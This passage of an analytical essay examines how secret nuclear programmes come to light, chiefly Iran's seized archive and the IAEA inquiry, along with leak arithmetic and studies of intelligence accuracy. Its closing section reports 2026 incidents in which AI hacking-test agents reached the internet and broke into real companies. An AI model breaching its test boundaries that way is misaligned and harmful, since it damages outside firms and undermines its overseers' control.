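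The amount of detail is good evidence that the archive is authentic. Faking tens of thousands of pages, plus photographs and videos of identifiable places, would be far more work than faking two letters about a nuclear programme, and every page would be another chance to make a mistake. The archive's agreement with earlier reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forger would have read those reports too. If Porter is right that Israel wrote the laptop files, a match between them and an archive supplied by Israel would prove nothing. The Belfer Center's *Commentary on "The Iran Nuclear Archive"* calls the team's report a valuable fact check on the claims of 2018. The report did correct some impressions, notably by making clear that the papers were old, but the team could check Israel's claims only against what Israel chose to show it.

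Iran denied everything, and its mission to the United Nations said it was "laughably absurd" to think Iran would leave sensitive files in a random warehouse in Tehran. This argument was weak, since Iraq had kept its nuclear papers in a railway wagon and then a safe house. In April 2021 Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, listed the theft of nuclear documents among Iran's recent security failures. He did not say that the pages Israel published were genuine, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that there had been nothing to steal.

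The archive as a whole is therefore very probably genuine. Israel may still have altered or withheld individual pages, and only someone with the complete set and the original paper could test for that. The United States and the IAEA were both doing their own checks in 2019, but neither has published a full account of its methods.

### Did the papers contradict the 2007 estimate?

In November 2007 American intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. By "nuclear weapons programme" they meant weapon design and secret uranium work, not the enrichment Iran had declared to the IAEA. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Israeli officials disagreed at the time, and some critics of Iran now cite the archive as evidence that the estimate was wrong.

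The archive confirms that an order came in late 2003 to stop the large-scale work. But the documents also describe meetings at which the programme's leaders decided to fill some remaining technical gaps. They would do part of the research openly, with civilian explanations, and part of it in secret because no civilian explanation was plausible. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker write that the effort continued on a smaller scale and with more camouflage.

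The disagreement is partly about what counts as halting a programme. People can say the programme ended in 2003 if they mean the effort to build five bombs, or that it continued if they mean all organised research that would help to build a bomb. The estimate left some room for the second view, because two of the bodies behind it, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme.

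The archive conflicts more directly with the IAEA's 2015 assessment. The agency had found some activities after 2003 but said they were not part of a coordinated effort, whereas the meetings show coordination. It had also found no credible evidence of relevant work after 2009. The archive can neither confirm nor refute that finding, because its documents largely end in the mid-2000s. Israeli officials, citing other intelligence, said that about 70 per cent of AMAD's staff had moved to a later defence organisation, SPND, under the same leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Keeping a team together makes a programme easier to restart, as Saddam's scientists had shown, but it does not prove that the team is designing a bomb.

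### From the papers to the ground

The IAEA began a new investigation after evaluating information it had received in 2018 and 2019. It asked Iran about four places: Turquzabad, Varamin, Lavisan-Shian and one it called "Marivan". It has not published a list of which questions came from the archive. Its reports refer to "all safeguards-relevant information", so readers have to work out the origin of each lead from other evidence.

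Israel almost certainly learned about Turquzabad, a warehouse yard in Tehran, from a source other than the archive. Netanyahu named it at the UN on 27 September 2018, saying that Iran had kept equipment and material from the weapons programme there. The IAEA later reported that the yard was in use from 2009 to 2018, and most of the archive's documents are from before that period. Israel showed the Harvard team no evidence about the yard beyond what was in the speech.

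Satellite pictures show that Iran removed large amounts of material in the months after Netanyahu's first announcement in April. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it may have warned Iran that Israel also knew about the second site. If so, inspectors lost the chance to see the equipment because Israel publicised the papers. From early November, the IAEA watched on commercial satellite images as somebody scraped and landscaped the ground.

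Samples that inspectors took in February 2019 contained particles of processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium with traces of an isotope made in reactors, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency concluded that containers at the yard had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. Some of the containers had left intact in 2018 for an unknown destination, though Iran says it dismantled them all on the spot.

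The archive is the most likely source of what the IAEA knows about Varamin, a site south-east of Tehran. The agency thinks that Iran ran a pilot plant there from 1999 to 2003 to process uranium ore and convert it for enrichment. It also knows how Iran sorted the equipment when it closed the plant. Albright and colleagues report that there were 13 shipping containers, arranged by how contaminated their contents were, and that Iran considered five of them "essential". Satellite images cannot show which containers mattered most to Iran. That detail looks like it came from an Iranian inventory, though an insider could also have described it.

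Iran demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004, but when inspectors took samples in August 2020 they still found particles consistent with uranium conversion. The agency believes that containers from the plant ended up in the yard at Turquzabad, but the work at Varamin does not account for all the kinds of uranium found in the yard.

The IAEA's 2015 assessment had already mentioned a large explosives experiment in 2003 at a location called Marivan. The real Marivan is a town near the Iraqi border, but Iran's reply to the agency places the bunker at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres to the south-east. Netanyahu had publicly identified a site near Abadeh in September 2019. Earlier intelligence had therefore reported the experiment under a misleading place name, and later Israeli material appears to have revealed where it happened. Iran complains that the IAEA relied on photographs from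 Israel for its findings about the site, and these probably came from the archive.

Iran started clearing buildings there in 2019, after the IAEA asked for access. Inspectors visited in August 2020 and found uranium particles, but they could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished. The agency thinks Iran had carried out explosive tests there with equipment for protecting neutron detectors, to prepare for an experiment that would have used nuclear material. It has no information about whether that experiment took place. In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for depleted uranium at the site. The agency then treated the matter as "no longer outstanding", but did not change its view of what Iran had been doing there.

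Inspectors knew about Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, long before the archive was seized. In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images showing that Iran had razed the site. By the time the IAEA visited that June, Iran had also removed much of the soil. The newer claim was that workers there had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003 to make neutron sources for testing. This claim probably came from the archive, and no dust sample supports it. In 2021 the IAEA decided that another visit would be pointless.

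The IAEA also had evidence from its own measurements, which did not depend on Israel. Its inspectors were trying to reconcile Iran's accounts for a laboratory in Tehran that had made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. In March 2022 they measured the uranium recovered from the laboratory's old waste and scrap, and the total did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected some of its figures in 2024, but measurement error could not explain the amount still missing from the original experiments. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA thinks the metal used at Lavisan-Shian came from about ten kilograms of undeclared metal made in this laboratory. The shortage does not prove this, because the agency cannot say whether the missing uranium was used up, mixed with declared stock or hidden.

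Iran let the inspectors into three of the sites in 2019 and 2020. It was still applying the Additional Protocol then, but stopped in February 2021. If Israel had obtained the papers three years later, the IAEA might have had the same leads but no practical way to follow them.

### Iran's explanations

Iran's fullest reply appears in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran says the case rests entirely on fabricated documents from an enemy that attacks its facilities and murders its scientists. It says Varamin was a plant for extracting sodium sulphate, and Turquzabad was an ordinary industrial yard for goods such as detergents, food and tyres. It says the explosions at Abadeh were to dispose of old munitions, and that scrap-metal scavengers took the building apart. It also says the city of Tehran needed the land at Lavisan-Shian for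 a road.

Forged documents could not explain the uranium particles found in the ground, though Iran is right that inspectors should be wary of information from Israel. Iran attributes the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage. It says its security services found clues to this, which it presented to the IAEA on 28 May 2025, three days before the agency's main report.

The contamination is much more likely to have come from Iran's own work than from sabotage, although sabotage is not an absurd idea, since Israel has sabotaged Iranian nuclear sites before. A saboteur would have had to plant several different kinds of uranium, some of which, Iran says, neither it nor the IAEA can explain. According to Iran's reply, the agency also found that particles at Turquzabad matched others from the Tehran laboratory, so the saboteur would probably have needed Iranian uranium. Iran did not offer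 evidence of sabotage until more than six years after the first samples.

Iran's legal objection is stronger than its account of the dust. In December 2015 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution that ended its consideration of Iran's past weapons work, and Iran says the agency has no right to reopen it. Some member states made a similar argument in 2019. Arnold and colleagues disagree, reading the resolution as leaving the agency free, and even obliged, to pursue new information about whether all of a country's nuclear material is under safeguards. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a state could keep undeclared uranium by hiding it until the Board ended its consideration.

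### The report of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment. The report, dated 31 May 2025, concluded that Iran had run an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It did not use the name AMAD or call the programme a weapons programme. Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, complain that the report covered only a few of about 15 other major AMAD sites discussed in the archive.

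Accounts of the report often mention "three locations", but its conclusions do not all apply to the same three. The table lists each group separately, using the IAEA's reports, the analysis by Albright and colleagues, and quotations in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

| Site | Uranium particles found in 2019–20 | Part of the programme before 2004 | Iran failed to declare nuclear material there |
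|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | No samples taken | Yes | Yes |
| Varamin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marivan | Yes | Yes | Not among the three named |
| Turquzabad | Yes | No, used for storage from 2009 | Yes |

Grossi, the agency's director general, added to the confusion in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 9 June. He named the three sites where inspectors had found particles, then said that "these three locations" had belonged to the programme and that Iran had failed to declare material at them. This wrongly suggests that a dust sample supported every conclusion, when the finding about Lavisan-Shian depends on documents and accounting.

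The report also supported a claim about the archive, that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. Albright and colleagues write that the IAEA had conclusive evidence of this. Iran called the accusation slander.

The agency was much more cautious about Iran's current activities. It said it had no credible indications of an undeclared structured programme still under way. Its main present concern was uranium that Iran had enriched openly, including more than 400 kilograms enriched to a level close to weapons grade.

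### Iran's claim to have Israeli papers

On 7 June 2025, a week after the report, Iranian state television announced that Iran's intelligence services had obtained thousands of secret Israeli documents, including some on nuclear sites. The intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, called them a treasure trove and promised to publish them. According to press reports, they may have come from a 2024 hack of an Israeli nuclear research centre.

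Iran released very little at first. Within days its media published a few letters and said these proved the IAEA had cooperated improperly with Israel. In September state television showed what it described as pictures from inside Dimona, along with personal details of people it said were Israeli nuclear scientists. No independent expert is known to have examined the originals.

Iran may well have stolen something, but a broadcast of selected pictures is much weaker evidence than the complete copies Israel gave to the IAEA and three other governments. The claims would also be harder to check on the ground, because Israel does not admit inspectors to Dimona. If Iran does have technical papers, the obvious first test would be to compare them with Vanunu's photographs and flow rates.

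### The Board's finding and the war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. It was the first such finding in two decades, Switch TV reported, and carried no immediate penalty. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined the attack, and within twelve days the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating.

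Iranian officials argued that the IAEA had prepared the way for the attack, and the foreign ministry's spokesman accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in the war. The accusation has some force, because Israel stole the archive, the agency investigated places Israel had identified, and the Board condemned Iran a day before the bombing began. But other evidence suggests that the archive did not cause the attack. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, six months before the report, and justified the attack by Iran's stock of enriched uranium and what he said were recent steps towards a weapon. Grossi said during the war that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend abroad, but nobody has shown that Israel would have held back without it.

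The IAEA told its Board in November 2025 that it had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June that year. Another war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum in June on ending the war, and that Grossi expected inspections to resume. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Iran insisted the key sites would stay closed until a final agreement.

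The sites were still closed to inspectors in November 2026. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and Grossi appealed there for immediate access in October. Inspectors visited the undamaged power station at Bushehr in September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had no access to other facilities. The agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material.

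Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

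The most pressing unknown is the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors had measured before the strikes and have not been able to check since. The archive cannot help them find it, because Iran enriched that uranium long after the period the documents cover.

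## How the cases compare as evidence

The table compares Iran's archive, the most recent of the main cases, with the earlier ones. The years run from the start of the secret work to when the public learned of it.

| Source | Motive | Who already knew | Years | How others checked it | Main error or gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu on Dimona, 1986 | Conscience, by his own account | The United States knew of the reactor by 1960 and of bombs by 1974 | 29 | Physicists tested his account and later his arithmetic | Plutonium output probably almost twice too high | Prison for him, no change in Israeli policy |
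| Engineer on Iraq's calutrons, 1991 | Asylum | Nobody is known to have identified them | 9 | Inspectors' photographs and satellite images | Reported claims about buried bunkers | Iraq declared the programme within weeks |
| Papers seized in Baghdad, 1991 | Inspectors took them | Inspectors suspected weapon design | Up to 10 | Iraq's later admissions | No progress report after May 1990 | Iraq acknowledged weapons research |
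| Hussein Kamel, 1995 | Family feud | The IAEA knew of gaps in Iraq's account | 5, for the crash programme | Iraq's admissions and hidden papers | He denied the crash programme | Iraq had confessed before inspectors met him |
| Hamza on Iraq, 2002 | Unclear, perhaps standing with his sponsors | Nothing to know, as the programme had ended | None | Dombey in print, then the Iraq Survey Group | He described a programme that did not exist | Part of the case for war |
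| Niger letters, 2001–03 | Unknown | Nothing to know | None | The IAEA compared them with genuine letters | Forged | Exposed less than two weeks before the invasion |
| Exiles on Natanz, 2002 | Bringing down Iran's government | Very probably the United States and the IAEA | 2 | Satellite images, then a visit | Called it a fuel production plant | Inspections, and a finding against Iran in 2005 |
| Photographs of al-Kibar, 2007 | Israeli spies took them | American analysts knew of the building but not its purpose | 11, to publication in 2008 | Matched to satellite images, then to the ruins | Did not show where the fuel was | Israel bombed the reactor |
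| Iran's archive, 2018 | Israeli spies took it | The IAEA and several governments knew of much of the work | 19 | Outside experts saw a selection, and inspectors took samples | No proven error, but only Iran has the rest | A new IAEA investigation |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Iraq supplied the starting date for the calutrons, and the date for Syria is an American estimate of when Syria's dealings with North Korea began. In some cases the public already had partial information. Outsiders had published estimates of Israel's arsenal before Vanunu spoke, and leaked files had described some of Iran's warhead work long before Israel took the archive.

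In most of the true cases, a foreign government had already noticed the main building, though at Tarmiya and al-Kibar it did not know what the building was for. Insiders and files were most useful for explaining a site's purpose and its owners' intentions.

Even good files can leave intentions partly unclear. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Iran's Atomic Archive* reports two discussions among former officials and inspectors in 2019 and 2021. The group accepted that Iran's leaders had approved the weapons programme, but some members pointed out that approving it was different from managing it. Separate centres of power might have run overlapping projects, which would look confusing from outside.

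Motive is a poor guide to accuracy. Kamel was feuding with his family and had helped to hide the weapons, yet he was broadly right that Iraq had destroyed them. Although the exile group had a strong motive to invent a plant at Natanz, the plant existed. The calutron engineer and Curveball both wanted asylum, but only the engineer had a real programme to describe. Better guides were whether the source had been in a position to know and whether anyone could check the claim independently.

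### Putting numbers on a claim

Probability theory offers a way to make these comparisons more exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the hidden programme exists than if it does not. An analyst can use it to update an earlier belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the analyst's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards.

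Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a secret enrichment plant, which is odds of 1 to 19. An exile group then announces that the plant exists. The analyst guesses that the group would do this 30 per cent of the time if there were a plant and 10 per cent of the time if there were not. The announcement is three times as likely if the plant exists, so the odds triple to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

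Next, somebody produces photographs from inside the plant, and experts with no connection to the exiles match them to a building in satellite images. If photographs that pass this test are fifty times as likely when the plant is real as when it is not, the odds rise to 150 to 19, a probability of about 89 per cent.

A newspaper then reports the same plant. If its information came from the same leak as the exiles' announcement, it would have printed the story whether or not the plant existed. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the analyst should stay at 89 per cent.

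Mistaking copies for separate reports can make an analyst far too confident. The CIA received three reports of a uranium deal with Niger, all based on the same forgeries. Suppose an analyst first gave the deal a 5 per cent chance of being real, and judged each report three times as likely to appear if it was real as if it was not. Treating the reports as independent would raise the estimate to 59 per cent, but counting them as one would raise it only to 14 per cent.

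The starting belief matters too. According to Davis and Kay, some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on calutrons even after inspectors had begun to understand their role. An analyst who initially put the chance of the secret plant at one in a thousand instead of 5 per cent could weigh the same announcement and photographs correctly and still reach only 13 per cent, because the starting estimate was bad.

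Finding nothing is also evidence, and its value depends on how likely inspectors were to find a plant if one existed. Suppose they visit the site that the exiles named, before any photographs appear, and see nothing suspicious. If they would miss a real plant 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls from 14 per cent to about 5. If they would miss it 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 12 per cent. Hamza's claim that the bomb designers worked under civilian cover made finding nothing weaker evidence, because inspectors would be more likely to miss designers who were hidden in this way.

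The calculation applies to one claim at a time. The al-Kibar photographs had a very high ratio for the claim that the building was a reactor and a much lower one for the claim that Syria was building a bomb. American officials gave the two claims separate confidence levels for the same reason.

Nobody has measured these ratios for real sources. Counting how many of the sites named by the Iranian exiles proved genuine would not give their ratio, because that count also depends on how many secret sites Iran had. An analyst would need to know how often the group would make such claims about a country with nothing to hide, and nobody can observe that. The method is still useful without precise figures, because it makes an analyst ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. By that test, Kamel's agreement with a figure Ekeus had just suggested was weak evidence, and Iraq's confession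 to the crash programme was much stronger.

### The chance that somebody talks

The same kind of arithmetic can describe how long a secret lasts. Suppose that *n* people share a secret for *t* years, and that each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any one year. Everybody has to stay silent every year for the secret to survive, so the chance of at least one exposing leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each person has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing a secret each year, a thousand people working for ten years would expose it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a hundred people. The size of a secret AI team would therefore matter as well as its loyalty.

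Iraq provides a rough test. Not all of the 27,000 people in Davis and Kay's estimate worked on the programme throughout the decade before the Gulf War, so a round assumption is 10,000 people for ten years, or 100,000 person-years. No leak is known to have exposed the calutrons in that time. If *p* had been 3 in 100,000, the chance of such a long silence would have been

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ 5 per cent

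A higher *p* would make the silence even less likely. So on these assumptions, the yearly chance that any one Iraqi would expose the programme was probably below about 3 in 100,000.

This result is fragile, partly because the headcount includes people who knew too little to expose the programme. A labourer who poured concrete at Tarmiya, for example, could not have revealed that it was an enrichment plant. If only a thousand people knew enough, *p* could be ten times higher, about 3 in 10,000, and still be consistent with the same silence.

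Iraq was also a police state, where engineers risked death if they talked and could not easily leave. The known defectors with detailed knowledge fled only after the war, so *p* probably depended on opportunity as well as loyalty. *p* would probably be higher in a country whose scientists can travel and speak to reporters.

Some leaks may also never have become public. An Iraqi could have told a foreign intelligence service about the calutrons, and the service could have disbelieved the report or kept it secret. The figure of 3 in 100,000 is therefore an estimate of how often people talked, were believed and had their story published.

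In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. He wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. He assumed that each of the three secrets had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years | Yearly chance per person |
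|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At Grimes's lowest rate, 10,000 Iraqis working for ten years would have had about a one in three chance of exposing the programme, so their silence would be unremarkable. At the FBI rate, it would be almost impossible. The Iraqi limit of about 30 in a million falls between the two. But Grimes's low rates are partly the result of the large headcounts he chose to favour the conspirators. He counted every employee of the National Security Agency, although he thought far fewer knew about the surveillance programme. A smaller headcount would raise his estimate of *p*.

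Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the one above. He works out the chance that at least one person leaks within a year and treats that as the yearly rate of exposure. The two formulas give nearly the same answer for Iraq but differ more for very large groups. For a hoax involving the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, Grimes finds that the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent in 3.7 years, while the formula above gives about 1.8 years.

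The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes calculated that, for a secret whose keepers gradually die, the chance of exposure by a given date would rise to a peak and then fall. It cannot fall, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equation and said that the chance never falls with time. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

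A more serious objection is that Grimes used only secrets that came out. If some people keep secrets much better than the staff in his three examples, he could not have counted their secrets. He acknowledged that this could make his estimate of *p* too high, but replied that his other assumptions were cautious and that even small conspiracies, such as Watergate, had come out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed secret, so it has the same problem. He is more convincing when he suggests that successful conspiracies probably last because few people know about them. That also fits Iraq, which employed thousands of people but told most of them very little.

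### How often governments get it right

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how well intelligence agencies detect nuclear programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 study, examined American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a bomb. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, and attributed this mainly to policy. By 2010 Montgomery was reporting overestimates in nine of the 16 cases, according to Koch's article *Weapons grade* in the University of Chicago's magazine.

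Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, found almost the reverse. He compared declassified Cold War estimates by American, British and German agencies, and reported on the website Good Authority in about 2018 that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. The continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. From the 1960s on, agencies that made mistakes were ten times as likely to underestimate a programme as to exaggerate it. Bollfrass considers the exaggerations about Iraq in 2003 a major exception.

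*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) falls between these results. It covers close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and finds that nearly 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy improved from poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early failures.

The disagreement comes partly from what each researcher counted. Montgomery's figure of nine in 16 treats each country as one case, so one serious misjudgement can decide a country's score. Bollfrass and the 2021 study counted individual estimates, and an agency may write many correct reports on a country before it makes a serious mistake.

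Scoring also requires judgement. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares what the three countries' agencies wrote about India and Argentina, includes a 1969 prediction by British intelligence that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but a minister who relied on it would have felt poorly informed. Later evidence can also change a score. In 2010 Montgomery gave the American claim that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme as an example of an overestimate. North Korea has since published photographs of its centrifuge halls, so the claim looks much better now, although the photographs do not show how far the programme had got when the Americans first made it.

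An agency's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to its chances of finding a hidden site. In 1979 and 1980 British analysts wrote that they had no evidence of a current Argentine weapons programme. Bollfrass scores these assessments as accurate. The analysts were right about Argentina's intentions, but they did not know that it was building a secret enrichment plant, its most sensitive facility. The relevant figure is the share of hidden plants that governments found while the plants were still hidden. None of these studies provides it, because nobody has a complete list of the plants.

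Bollfrass's other findings complicate the leak formula. A bigger programme employs more people who might talk, but he found that agencies assessed large, complex programmes less accurately. Both can be true, because an agency can know that a programme exists and still misjudge its size or progress. He also found that estimates tended to be better when the IAEA had stronger inspection rights. Even inspectors who only check declared plants make secret work nearby harder to hide, and agencies used the inspectors' findings as raw intelligence.

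### Why governments withhold what they know

A government that discovers a hidden site may want inspectors to act on it but fear that sharing the evidence will reveal its sources or methods. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes this problem. If a photograph could have come from only one official's computer, anyone who sees it can work out whose security failed. The official's government can then fix the weakness or hunt for the agent.

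Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can reduce the problem if it keeps secrets well, because it can study the intelligence and act on it without showing it to every member state. Using new data on what governments told the IAEA, they found that governments shared more after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing supports their argument directly. The fall in suspected sites is harder to interpret, because states may have built fewer secret plants or hidden them better. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) concludes that sharing intelligence is essential for checking arms control agreements, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and inspectors.

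Iran has obtained confidential IAEA documents, so governments have good reason to hold back details that would identify a source. But inspectors who do not see the evidence cannot work out a likelihood ratio for themselves, and have to rely on the track record of the government that supplied the tip. Carnegie and Carson add that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence over the IAEA.

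Governments have reasons to stay silent besides protecting sources. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken the rules against nuclear weapons. A state may conclude that cheating carries little shame if it learns that many others are doing it, or decide that it needs a bomb if it learns that its neighbour is building one. In their model, a powerful government that enforces the rules publishes what it knows when it has enough leverage to make the offender stop, but may prefer to keep others in doubt if it thinks the programme is irreversible. They report that declassified American documents fit this pattern.

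*Improving Role of Intel*, an article on the CIA's website, describes a similar calculation. It says that American policymakers decided, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of stopping the programmes of North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan once these were fully under way. That makes Washington's long silence about Dimona easier to understand than a wish to protect a source would, since Vanunu had already published the photographs.

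Neither theory fully explains al-Kibar. The photographs stayed secret first to protect the planned strike, and then to avoid a war and protect talks with North Korea. Whatever the reason for secrecy, estimates of how often people talk will leave out leaks that governments keep secret.

### The programmes missing from the table

Every genuine programme in the comparison is there because it eventually came to light. A programme that a state successfully kept hidden, whether since closed or still running, would be missing. The cases therefore cannot show what share of hidden programmes insiders expose.

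They also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that many programmes start in the same year and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposure in every year that follows. On average they would stay hidden for ten years. But a researcher who looked after ten years would see only the 65 per cent exposed by then, which would have stayed hidden for 4.6 years on average. The researcher would underestimate the average by more than half, because the programmes that stay hidden longest would be missing from the sample.

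None of the routes in the table exposed Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina revealed itself. A CIA document of November 1985 claimed that American intelligence had known about the plant since 1981, but earlier American assessments had not mentioned it. Bollfrass suggests that the Americans may have spotted the building without understanding what it was. He quotes a former Argentine official who said that the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to visit because of satellite images, and that the Argentines had camouflaged everything and staged a false tour. The American records that might show what the Americans knew are still classified. If Argentina had quietly closed the plant instead of announcing it, the public might never have heard of it.

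False claims also go missing. Intelligence services presumably turn away many fabricators and forgers without telling anyone, as American officials turned Hamza away in 1994. The false stories that became famous are mostly those that somebody powerful believed, so counting only the cases in the table would give a poor estimate of how often such sources lie.

A better test would be to search countries at random and see what they were hiding. The nearest equivalents are searches of countries that had kept outsiders out until a defeat or a change of government. Inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 found a calutron programme that no government is known to have identified. The Iraq Survey Group, searching after the invasion of 2003, found no revived nuclear programme, although defectors had described one. In Syria in 2026, inspectors found 73 tonnes of uranium that no insider is known to have reported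 to them. Three searches are too few to give a rate, and the countries were not chosen at random, since each was already under suspicion. But two of the three searches found something important that insiders had not revealed.

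## AI company insiders: what has leaked and what the law protects

Employees of American AI companies can change jobs, travel abroad and talk to reporters, so their employers' secrets ought to come out sooner than Iraq's did. Several did come out in 2026, but employees seldom revealed them. Most of the facts came from a company that an AI system had hacked, from newspapers, or from the AI companies themselves. Employees may stay quiet partly because American rules protect those who go to the authorities but not those who go to a newspaper.

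### Contracts, warnings and resignations

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help, because most protect people who report a breach of the law, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

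The exit agreements had been kept secret, and anyone with a copy could check the wording. The letter made public what some employees feared and why they felt unable to say more, but it did not reveal a hidden model or accident.

A researcher who resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026 also offered an opinion. The researcher wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The researcher had seen the work up close and may be right, but a forecast gives outsiders no evidence to inspect. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety, but it does not say that the resignation prompted the disclosure.

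In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public learned of the dispute but could not tell who was right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that because retaliation is so hard to prove, cases like this discourage other employees from speaking up.

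### How the accidents of 2026 became public

Most of the hidden facts that emerged in 2026 concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Companies test how well their agents can hack by giving them imitation targets on a closed network. In several of these tests, agents reached the internet and broke into real companies.

In OpenAI's case, the first disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Reuters then reported that the agent responsible had also broken into a customer of another technology firm, Modal.

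On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test network connected to the internet. Anthropic reported the hacks itself, though nine days earlier OpenAI's admission had given every AI company a reason to check its own tests.

Google stayed silent for longer. In May the security firm Irregular tested one of Google's Gemini models against an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular had left internet access open by mistake. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), the model guessed passwords to enter a real company's service in one run, and used login details from public files online in two others. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until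 the Wall Street Journal asked about the intrusions, and it confirmed them on 18 September.

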